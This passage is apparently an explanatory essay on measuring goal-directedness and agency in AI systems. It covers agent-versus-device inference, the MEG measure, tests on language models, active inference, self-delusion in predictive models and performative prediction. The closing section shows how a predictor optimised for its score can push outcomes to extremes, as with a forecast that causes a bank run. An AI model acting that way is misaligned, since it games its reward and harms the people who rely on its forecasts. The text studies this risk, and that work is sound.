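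The object that switches goals scores 30.3 when the observer considers agents that can switch goals. When the observer considers only agents that keep one goal throughout, the score is 92.1 and the verdict changes to "device". The object's path is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the kinds of agent the observer thought to include.

A more general version includes every device that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some of those programs are planners, so a device can imitate any agent by including a planning program. This adds a fixed length to the device's program, and the evidence for an agent can never exceed the penalty for that extra length, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising programs for their running time, but then everything may start to look like an agent, because agents'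 planning time isn't penalised. They suggest a separate penalty for agents to compensate, but no observation can determine how large it should be.

In the test room, the method can produce a permanent tie between devices and agents. This happens if the devices are thermostats with every possible setting and the agents are planners with every possible limit. Because the room loses 1 degree an hour, a planner with a limit of 18 behaves exactly like a thermostat set to 19, and every other limit has a matching setting too. If the observer gives matching entries equal weight, the probability that the controller is an agent stays at one half whatever the heater does. The behaviours match because the room is so simple, regardless of what is inside either controller.

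### How well one goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a list of devices. In their definition, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising that function predicts it well. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a decision and a utility function that it might be optimising.
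2. For every average utility that is achievable, find the policy that achieves exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does.
4. Calculate how much better it predicts than giving every action the same probability.

With n possible actions, the score is

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log π(action | observation) − log(1/n) ) ]

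The maximum is over the policies π from step 2, the average E is over the system's actual behaviour, and the sum is over its decisions. A clumsy system can count as goal-directed because the policies in step 2 cover every level of success.

Take a mouse that sees whether a piece of cheese is on its left or its right, each equally likely, and goes one way. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p, the best-fitting policy also does so with probability p, and the formula becomes

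MEG = p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) + ln 2

| Chance of going towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

The score rises slowly at first, because a mouse that finds the cheese 60 per cent of the time is hard to tell from a lucky one. A mouse that always goes left scores 0, although its behaviour is regular, because it finds the cheese only half the time. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as a perfect cheese-seeker. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely a level of performance is to be an accident, and they note that one could add a minus sign to the score for systems that do worse than chance.

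Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, provably leaves the score unchanged. The score is 0 for random behaviour and reaches its maximum when there is a single best action and the system always takes it. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, because a larger problem allows more evidence of goal-directedness. A system also scores 0 for anything it can't affect, so the screen forecast has no goal-directedness towards the room's temperature, however accurate it is.

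By a further theorem, if a system can influence next week only through what happens tomorrow, it is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An investigator therefore doesn't have to wait a week to find evidence of the longer-term goal.

The experiments used a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row, a goal in the top right corner and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. When the researchers raised the share of random moves in a good policy from 10 to 60 per cent, its score for the real reward fell from 2.4 to 0.04, and its score for the best-fitting reward that a small neural network could find fell from 26.1 to 1.0.

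The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is large for a policy that was mostly pursuing the real reward. A likely reason is that MEG is based on a model in which agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these random moves were as likely to lead off the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the score depends on an assumption about how agents make mistakes as well as on their goals.

In a second experiment, the researchers made the goal larger. An optimal policy's score for the real reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting reward stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked like it was pursuing only those.

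The result also depends on which variables the investigator considers. Any system that never acts at random scores the maximum for some utility function over its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be uninformative. For the language model in the test room, it is better to consider the temperature together with the instructions in the log. Without the instructions, a model that keeps the room at 18 for one caretaker and 21 for another would look inconsistent.

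If each hour in the room example is treated as a separate choice, the planner and the copy both score 0.69 per hour on MEG for the goal of keeping the room at 18 or above as cheaply as possible. The thermostat gets the same score with a limit of 17, and the forecast trigger with a limit of 20. MEG therefore distinguishes all four from the screen forecast, but not from one another unless a particular limit is specified.

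### Tests on language models

A language model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability, not because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (possible result − random result)

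Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 centimetres on average. The model measures single blocks well enough to reach 17.4 centimetres, but it reaches only 16.8. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its skill would allow, which is 1.8 / 2.4, or 0.75.

The blocks in the tests were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, so measuring a block several times gave a more accurate estimate. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they also had to build the towers while the program replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs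 for each combination of task and number of blocks.

No model clearly used its full abilities on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and remarked that it should probably measure again, but continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting trait.

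These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are out of date. The method measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt, which would limit it for newer models too. A model that measures each block only once may be very effectively pursuing a different goal it learned in training, such as finishing quickly.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids it could see in full. The model chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task rather than the look of a particular grid.

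The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys are worth having, so the instruction in the prompt was probably not the only influence on its behaviour.

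Arghal and colleagues then trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The map was blurred, but it usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness, though some matches would occur by chance. The evidence is also mostly correlational. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

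Tests on larger models have used looser measures. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 written plans from games of the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5 per cent of its plans, Claude in 3.1 per cent and GPT-5.1 in 0.4 per cent. Turns with plans that mentioned the objective gained more territory on average (5.2 against 4.1). But Gemini also mentioned the objective more often when it was already close to winning, so its success may have led to the mentions rather than the reverse. A model can also pursue victory without mentioning it in its plans.

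*Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys such criteria, including Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, which examines how stable a system's goal is. The lowest level covers purely reactive behaviour. At the second level, a system can restate a goal, but people can easily talk it out of pursuing it. At the third, it keeps the goal within a single context. Distinguishing persistent systems from distractible ones is useful for managing risk, but persistence is not enough to identify an agent, since a thermostat is also very hard to distract.

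### Whether the score describes the system

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of their examples are stronger than others. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They say that random behaviour is indistinguishable from the best behaviour in both cases. This is true, but MEG is 0 in both cases if the outcome really doesn't depend on what the mouse does. A planner with a broken heater would also score 0 for the room's temperature. These scores are correct because the behaviour provides no evidence, but they don't show that the planner has stopped planning.

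Their argument about how precisely behaviour can identify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want this piece, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger. The planner's behaviour likewise fits "keep the room at 18 or above", "keep the people comfortable" and "keep the room at 18 or above until May". An investigator can distinguish any two of these with a suitable experiment, for example by waiting until May, but other goals will always fit all the behaviour observed so far.

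Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system helps, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. They criticise, among others, Xu and Rivera (2024), who in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* trained a classifier to detect whether a language model had learned from feedback on a few tokens or on all of them, and treated sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. But Xu and Rivera's classifier used the models' activity while running, not their weights, and it also worked on models trained with a different set of mathematics problems. The experiment with small networks therefore doesn't refute their result, although it is still doubtful that learning from sparse feedback is the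 same as having a goal.

The general charge is partly right. The observer chooses the variables, the candidate goals and the expected pattern of mistakes, and the object that switched balloons shows that these choices can reverse a verdict. But two observers who make the same choices get the same number, and the system's later behaviour can contradict it. If the goal "keep the room at 18 or above" predicts the heater's behaviour badly tomorrow, an observer's perspective doesn't make the prediction any better. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them. They would rather study goal-directed behaviour in realistic simulations with several agents, but researchers would still have to decide what counts as persistence in those simulations.

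### Conditions on what happens inside

Kagan and colleagues think that behaviour alone is an inadequate guide to agency. The best poker player can lose through bad luck, and systems that behave alike can work very differently. They propose a necessary condition based on how a system processes information:

- Class I systems respond to the present input and have no memory.
- Class II systems also have internal states that depend on past inputs, but the rule for combining the two never changes.
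- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. If T is the rule, I the input and R the response, a simple Class III system follows

R(t) = T_t[I(t)] and T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R(t))

where G is the rule for changing the rule. Kagan and colleagues also add random noise to the response.

This condition excludes the thermostat, the trigger and the copy. It also excludes the ordinary planner, which chooses its action from the current temperature by a fixed procedure. The planner that refits its equation is in Class III. The hierarchy therefore separates systems that learn from systems that don't, and groups the ordinary planner with its copy.

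The boundaries between the classes are also not entirely firm. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same thing, in Class II. A more serious problem is that G is itself a fixed rule. If an observer counts T as part of the system's internal state, the system has memory and an unchanging rule, which puts it in Class II. The classification therefore depends on what the observer counts as rule and as state, although the proposal was meant to avoid dependence on the observer.

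Their own demonstrations use inputs and outputs. They fed varying signals into three simulated systems and checked whether the strength and timing of the response drifted, which happened only in the adaptive system. This supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, that behaviour under ordinary conditions isn't enough and that well-chosen inputs can reveal much more.

### The planner and its copy

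In the ordinary room, the planner and the copied controller do the same thing at every temperature, so any measure based on their behaviour there must give them the same score. This is fine if the score is meant to summarise how well a goal predicts that behaviour, but it is a defect if someone uses the score to forecast what the systems will do elsewhere, which is what a safety researcher usually wants to know. MacDermott and colleagues concede this limit and add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings.

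Some new conditions separate the two controllers and others don't:

| Condition | Planner | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Room at 19, losing 2 degrees an hour, planner has the new equation | On | Off |
| The same room, planner has the old equation | Off | Off |
| Room at 19, planner knows that a delivery will hold the door open in the second hour | On | Off |
| Room at 18, people lower the limit to 15 | Off | On |

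The formula from *Agents and Devices* shows how much one such hour changes the observer's belief. Suppose the observer thinks the system is equally likely to be a planner with a limit of 18 or a thermostat set to 19, and expects either to do what its description predicts nine times in ten. The room is at 19 and loses 2 degrees an hour. If the heater comes on, the probability that the system is a planner rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and after a second such hour it is 0.99. If the heater stays off, the probability falls to 0.1 and the room drops to 17. Both descriptions then predict heating, so further hours don't change the probability.

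Lowering the limit resembles instrumental devaluation, a test psychologists use on animals, and by that test the copy acts from habit. In the animal version, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. A rat that was pressing to get the food now presses less, while a rat that was pressing from habit carries on. Everitt and colleagues draw the same distinction between goal-directed behaviour, which depends on the value of the outcome, and habit, which is relatively insensitive to it.

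The test also works on the language model. An investigator can add a line to the log in which the caretaker asks for 15 degrees instead of 18, and the model passes one trial if its next command leaves the heater off. In a similar test, researchers warmed *E. coli* while oxygen was plentiful. The bacteria prepared for an oxygen shortage that wasn't coming, much as the copy keeps heating the room to 18 degrees when nobody wants it that warm.

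A better copy could pass all these tests. Someone could train it on the planner's choices in thousands of different rooms, with the limit, the rate of heat loss and the delivery schedule as inputs. To tell the copy from the planner, an investigator would then need to find a condition that the training had missed, and that condition could go into the next round of training. If no gaps were left, only examining the copy's internal workings could show whether it computed a forecast before it acted.

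## Forecasts that serve as decisions

The planner forecasts what each heating schedule would do and then picks one. In the test room, the program runs whatever command the language model predicts, so there is no separate step of choosing. People can also use the same sentence to predict or to decide. "I'm going to heat the room" may be a prediction or the announcement of a decision. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe refused to base a theory of intention on an intuitive sense of the difference.

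### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe compares two lists. One is a shopping list that a shopper carries round a shop, and the other is a detective's record of what the shopper puts in the basket. If both lists include apples but the basket contains pears, the detective has made a mistake in the record and should correct the list, while the shopper has made a mistake in the shopping and should swap the pears for apples. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit".

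The comparison suggests a test for machines. An investigator causes a mismatch between a forecast and its outcome, then observes whether the system revises the forecast or acts to change the outcome. The mismatch is necessary because a forecast that always comes true could be either a prediction or a decision.

When the broken window made the self-retraining planner's forecast false, the planner corrected its figure for heat loss, as the detective would correct the record. It also turned the heater on and kept its limit at 18, as the shopper would change the basket to match the list. By this test, the planner contains both kinds of list, with the heat-loss figure in the detective's kind and the limit in the shopper's. The thermostat has only a shopping list, the setting on its dial.

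The forecast trigger fits neither description because its forecast works like an alarm, which succeeds if the predicted event never happens. When the forecast turns out false, the trigger doesn't revise its subtraction or act to make the forecast come true.

### Intentions as beliefs

The philosopher David Velleman thought that an intention is a kind of belief about what one will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes his early definition of intentions as "self-fulfilling expectations" motivated by a desire for their fulfilment. On this view, people want to know what they are doing, and someone who expects to go for a walk can satisfy that desire by going. Marušić and Schwenkler's *Intending is Believing* defends a simpler version, in which intending to do something is just believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it.

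Paul Grice objected that this would make a decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking", since people rarely have enough evidence in advance that they will do what they decide to do. The planner suggests a partial answer. Any schedule it adopted would turn out as forecast, so its forecast will be well founded. But it chooses among the schedules by the limit of 18 and the cost of heating, neither of which is a belief about what will happen.

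Michael Bratman raised what he called the problem of promiscuity. If people have a general tendency to make their expectations come true, someone who expects to trip over a step should feel some pull towards tripping. Few people do, so an intention must be more than an expectation that tends to fulfil itself. The language model in the test room does have this problem. If the caretaker in the log seems to type the wrong command often, the model may predict a wrong command, and the program will run it.

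### Predictions that the body makes true

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, explains movement in a similar way. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations that a raised arm would produce. The prediction is false at first because the arm is still down, but the brain holds it fixed while reflexes in the spinal cord contract the muscles until the sensations match. The brain also has to give little weight to the evidence that the arm is down, or it would correct the prediction and the arm wouldn't move.

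The theory measures mismatch by a quantity called free energy. In a very simple case, leaving out constants, it is

F = (s − μ)² + (μ − η)²

Here s is the sensed temperature, μ is the system's estimate of the temperature, and η is the temperature it expected beforehand. Suppose the system expected 20 degrees and senses 16. If only the estimate can change, the best value is 18, halfway between them, and F is 8. Giving the first term three times the weight of the second would move the estimate to 17, and giving the second term three times the weight of the first would move it to 19.

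The system can reduce F to zero in two ways. It can lower its expectation to 16, as the detective would, or heat the room to 20, as the shopper would. The formula is the same in both cases, so the direction of fit depends on which quantities the system can change. If nothing can revise the expectation, the system can reduce F only by heating the room, and the expectation works as a goal.

### Preferences written as probabilities

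For choices that involve looking ahead, active inference uses expected free energy. A common form is

G(policy) = −E[ln P(o)] − expected information gain

The system picks the policy with the lowest G. P(o) is the probability of observation o under the system's preferences, and E averages over the observations its model forecasts under a given policy. A modeller can turn any utility function U into such probabilities by making P(o) proportional to e^U(o).

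The planner loses 10 points if the room falls to 17. If 17 and "18 or above" are the only two observations, the conversion gives 17 a probability of about 1 in 22,000. With the room at 18 and a 0.2 chance of sun, leaving the heater off gives an average of 8, the same as the planner's expected loss. G also includes an information term, which the planner's expected loss lacks. Looking at the sky would show whether the sun is coming out, and this lowers G by 0.50, the uncertainty in a 0.2 chance. An active inference system therefore has a reason to look at the sky before it decides.

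The system now gives 17 degrees two very different probabilities. Its model forecasts 17 with probability 0.8 if the heater stays off, while its preferences assign 17 a probability of 1 in 22,000. Only the 0.8 is a forecast in the ordinary sense, and the other number expresses a preference as a probability. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, keep the two apart and compare them to beliefs and desires, though they note that some researchers want to treat everything as expectation. Keeping them apart seems right, because reversing the planner's limit would change only the preference probabilities.

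### Fitting these models to AI systems

Wilson, Friston and colleagues propose using active inference to assess agency in AI systems. They borrow the method from computational psychiatry, where researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's behaviour and look for the parameters that explain it. They want to find out whether a system's actions come from beliefs and preferences, follow sensibly from them, and have causes an observer can trace.

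Wilson and colleagues' worked example is a small simulation of an animal in a T-shaped maze. The animal can go left, go right or visit a cue first, and it may find cheese or receive a shock. The researchers alter the animal's internal model and measure its empowerment, which is how much information its actions carry about what it will observe. They use these measurements to distinguish zero, intermediate and high agency.

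Empowerment is easy to calculate in the test room. Heating or not heating for one hour leads to two different temperatures, so empowerment over one hour is 1 bit. The planner's eight three-hour schedules lead to only four different final temperatures, so over three hours it is 2 bits. If the heater breaks and the planner's model includes the fault, empowerment is 0. Empowerment measures how much a system could do, so it doesn't show whether the system is trying to do anything. The planner, the reversed planner, and a program that uses the same model but switches the heater at random all have the same empowerment.

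The model may also be too easy to fit. Wilson and colleagues write that rationality is "guaranteed given the agent's generative model", so they attribute unexpected behaviour to mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences. An investigator who can always add an unusual preference can make the model fit any system, just as even a stone can be described as a perfect maximiser of a suitably chosen utility function. A fairer test would be to fit the model to the heater's behaviour on ordinary days, then check whether it predicts the system's behaviour after someone rewires the heater.

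López-Díaz and Gershenson object that the mathematics applies too widely. Pendulums, power grids and candles may all have probabilistic steady-state descriptions, meaning that they spend most of their time in certain states and tend to return to them. An observer can call those states "expected" and say that a candle flame acts to avoid surprise when it straightens after a draught. López-Díaz and Gershenson conclude that the formalism alone can't identify agents, and they use it only as a modelling tool within their theory of self-maintenance.

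This objection is strong against anyone who thinks a good fit is enough, but weaker if an investigator can find the expectation inside the system and change it. Changing the planner's limit from 18 to 15 changes when it heats, whereas a candle has no separate number for how upright its flame should be that an investigator could change.

### When a system treats its own guess as evidence

A language model whose predictions control something can make a mistake that doesn't arise when it only predicts. Suppose the caretakers who wrote the logs could see the sky but never wrote down the weather. When the room was at 18, they left the heater off only if the sun was out, which was true one hour in five, and the sun then kept the room at 18. So in every log, the reading after an "off" at 18 is also 18.

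A model that has learned these logs gives "off" a probability of 0.2 at 18 degrees. After an "off", it predicts 18 degrees with certainty. Both predictions are correct while a caretaker is typing, because a caretaker's "off" is evidence of sun.

Now suppose a program draws commands at random using the model's probabilities. One time in five it draws "off", whatever the weather. The model processes this "off" in the log as if a caretaker had chosen it, so it infers that the sun is out and again predicts 18 with certainty. But the sun is out in only one hour in five, so four times out of five the room falls to 17.

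*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its smallest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model of the expert gives each box a probability of one half, but once it picks a box, it assigns probability one to the prize being there.

To repair the mistake, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, which Ortega and colleagues write as do(action). The program's random draw then replaces the caretaker's rule for typing, so the command no longer depends on the weather:

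P(18 | off) = 1

P(18 | do(off)) = P(sun) = 0.2

Later observations may not correct the delusion, as Ortega and colleagues show with a game that has five levers. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert in the training data pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The model starts by giving each lever a probability of 0.2 of being the best. The table, calculated from these figures, shows how the probability for a lever changes after the model pulls it.

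| Belief that this lever is best | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before pulling it | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After pulling it, before the result | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After a win | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| After a loss | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The deluded model gives the lever a higher probability of being the best after a losing pull than before it. Choosing the lever multiplies the model's odds that it is best by 6, and losing divides them by 3, so each losing pull doubles them. After ten losses in a row, the model would put the probability at over 99 per cent.

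Ortega and colleagues print three 20-round runs of each kind, deluded and with interventions. In one deluded run, the model pulled the same bad lever 19 times and won only five rounds, and in another it mostly pulled a different bad lever. In all three runs with interventions, the model was mostly pulling the best lever by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

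The repair is hard to apply to a language model because nothing in the text distinguishes the model's own words from anyone else's. Ortega and colleagues suggest a training method in which the model acts, an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals the ideal action, and the training program scores the model on the probability it gave that action. They regard learning the same thing from recordings alone as an open problem. If the model chooses differently from the recorded expert, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. More recordings won't help if they all leave out the same facts, but in the heating example, recording the weather in the log would fix the problem.

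### Planning as though someone else will finish

A predictor can also be wrong about its own later moves. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrates it with a card game. In each of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes later, and a player who starts with a diamond but later chooses a heart loses.

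Suppose a model has learned from players who choose at random, and someone asks it to predict a winner's moves. A random player has a one in eight chance of starting with a diamond and winning, and a one in four chance of starting with a heart and winning. Two thirds of winners therefore started with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time. This is a mistake, because the model would choose two more diamonds and win if it started with one. It favors hearts because random players who start with a diamond usually lose.

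Training the model again on its own winning games corrects this. After each round of training, the model predicts the moves of a winner among players like its previous self:

| Games the model learned from | Chance that it starts with a diamond | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Its own wins, one round of retraining | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Two rounds | 0.67 | 0.83 |
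| Three rounds | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this retraining process leads to the best possible policy in the limit, provided that the original players had some chance of taking every action. When they retrained a small network to play noughts and crosses against a random opponent, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds. Its measured incoherence did not fall, but the proof guarantees a fall only in the limit. In a game about opening a padlock with a partly hidden code, retraining cut a measure of self-delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but the network still lacked the hidden part of the code, and its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

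Retraining on wins also changes why the network makes its moves. At first, it opens with a heart because of how random players' games turned out. Later, it opens with a diamond because this wins when the network makes the remaining moves itself. If someone changed the prizes and repeated the training, its moves would change too, so the network and its training process together would be an agent by the definition in *Discovering Agents*. Douglas and colleagues note that developers could instead deliberately leave such flaws in place to limit what a simulated agent can do.

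### Whether learning to act makes a worse predictor

Companies usually turn a base language model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it further. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions. The RLHF versions were worse at predicting web pages, scientific papers, news stories and even conversations with assistants. They were still worse after both they and the base models were trained further on each kind of text.

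The RLHF models were better than the base models at predicting their own text. When continuing it, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, an RLHF model's most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 of the 100 answers to a prompt. Li and colleagues think these passages serve as an outline, because a system can plan a long answer only if it can roughly predict what it will write later.

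They argue that the trade-off may be fundamental for a model of fixed capacity. An agent benefits from narrowing the range of its own possible futures, while a predictor of arbitrary text has to give some probability to every plausible continuation. This gives good reason to expect some conflict, but assumes that the network can't separate the two tasks. A network that could tell when it was acting might narrow its predictions only then.

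Later work suggests that some networks do this to a degree. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next token. Assistants were three to four times less uncertain about their own output than about other text. The difference was largest in the assistant's part of a conversation and generally grew with model size. A base model that read the same texts was hardly more certain about one model's writing than another's. These results count against a uniform loss of breadth, but the study measured confidence rather than accuracy, so they don't overturn the finding that RLHF models predict ordinary text worse.

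The researchers also asked models to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. The assistant's choice was largely settled before its first word. When the researchers began its answer with a different food, its uncertainty rose, whereas the base model's fell. The base model treated the added words as more information about the document, while the assistant reacted more as if they departed from a plan. This is some evidence for a change in direction of fit, although rising uncertainty isn't the same as steering back to the original food.

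A model that could recognise its own text would have part of what it needs to avoid self-delusion. But the deluded lever-puller also becomes more certain after reading its own words. That added certainty is reasonable when a model is predicting its own next words, but not when it is predicting the weather. G. and Lindsey did not test which of these happens in systems that use tools, and they worked with models well behind the leading ones.

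Li and colleagues suggest combining a separate world model with an agent model, and developers have started to build world models for this purpose. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how an environment will respond and is used to train agents. When the model simulates web search, it has the answer the agent is looking for and must leave that answer out of the results of unrelated queries. Using separate world and agent models separates forecasting consequences from choosing actions, as the planner does.

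### Whether the whole is an agent

The argument that the language model, its log and the program together form an agent starts from what they do. A cold reading leads to a command that warms the room, and a new instruction in the log changes when the program sends that command. Similarly, someone who predicted what a good doctor would prescribe and then gave patients the drugs would be practising medicine. Levine adds that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

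There is also evidence that models reach decisions by a process rather than just reciting likely actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small OpenAI model navigating a maze. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices. When the model reasoned in writing before it moved, its moves fitted these beliefs and preferences better, and the average shortfall fell from 0.47 to 0.27. When the researchers gave it the reasoning from a different decision, its move followed that reasoning. The shortfall is a rough measure, however, because their estimate of the model's preferences predicted only 45 per cent of its moves in new positions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions.

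The same experiments also support the opposing view. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into the wall. A system can therefore have a correct forecast available without its decision depending on it.

The main argument against treating these forecasts as decisions is that the language model has no standard for how warm the room should be. G. and Lindsey describe a common view on which a base model is a simulator that can play any character in its training data and identifies with none of them. If the log suggests a caretaker who sleeps through the night, the best prediction may be that no command comes, and the room gets cold. The model has made no mistake by the standard of its training, which rewarded accurate prediction of text and never the results of using it. Its output is therefore still a forecast, even though a program now acts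 on it.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different systems. The base model alone corrects only its forecasts, and only during training. The whole arrangement corrects the room's temperature, and so passes the error-correction test, as long as the log describes a careful caretaker. Somebody could edit the log, but that doesn't matter much, since an engineer could also edit the planner's limit.

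More seriously, the system can lose its goal without anyone editing anything. Suppose nine in ten logs come from careful caretakers, who miss a needed "on" once in a hundred times, and the rest come from careless ones, who miss half of them. When the room first needs heat, the model gives "on" a probability of 0.94. If the program draws a miss, that is evidence of a careless caretaker, so the probability of "on" next time falls to 0.57. After a second miss, it falls to 0.50. An unlucky draw has turned a fairly reliable controller into one that heats the room only about half the time it should, even though the room and the instructions are the same.

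This is another case of self-delusion, but the model is mistaken about who is typing rather than about the weather. If it treated its own misses as interventions, the probability would stay at 0.94. An investigator can check for this by adding a few missed commands to the log and seeing whether the model still turns the heater on at the next cold reading. The planner passes this test however often it has failed before, because its decision depends only on the temperature and the limit.

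## Predictors rewarded for outcomes they influence

A forecast can affect what happens without being wired to any device, if people read it and act on it. The forecast on the screen in the test room came true because everyone ignored it. If someone had read "17 degrees in three hours" and switched on the heater, the screen would have been an effector.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues wrote about performative prediction, in which announcing or using a prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. Fornasiere and colleagues note that other fields had already found this effect, which sociologists call a self-fulfilling prophecy and economists call reflexivity. A forecast that is still correct after people react to it is a fixed point.

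There can be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of those forecasts is correct if the newspaper prints it. All three meet Rosen's concordance condition, which only compares a forecast with what later happens. An honest newspaper could therefore print any of them, and its choice would strongly affect whether the bank survives.

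### When the accurate forecast scores worst

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. A common one is squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 50 per cent chance whatever the forecast, an honest forecast of 0.5 has an average error of 0.25, while a forecast of 0 has an average error of 0.5.

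In an invented example of how this can fail, the screen shows the probability p that the room will be cold tonight. People who expect a cold room go out, which makes the room more likely to get cold. If the probability of a cold room is 0.1 + 0.8p, the expected squared error is 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

| Reported probability | Resulting probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
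| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The only accurate report is 0.5, and it has the worst score. Reporting 0 or 1 is wrong by 0.1, but it makes the evening much easier to predict, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it. A predictor optimised for its score will push the room towards one extreme, and both extremes score equally well.

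Squared error also gives an alarming result for the bank. An accurate forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.09, but announcing that a run is certain has an expected squared error of only 0.054, the lowest of any report. A newspaper that minimised this error would therefore announce that a run was certain, and the announcement would cause one with a probability of about 95 per cent.

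### What better scoring rules can do

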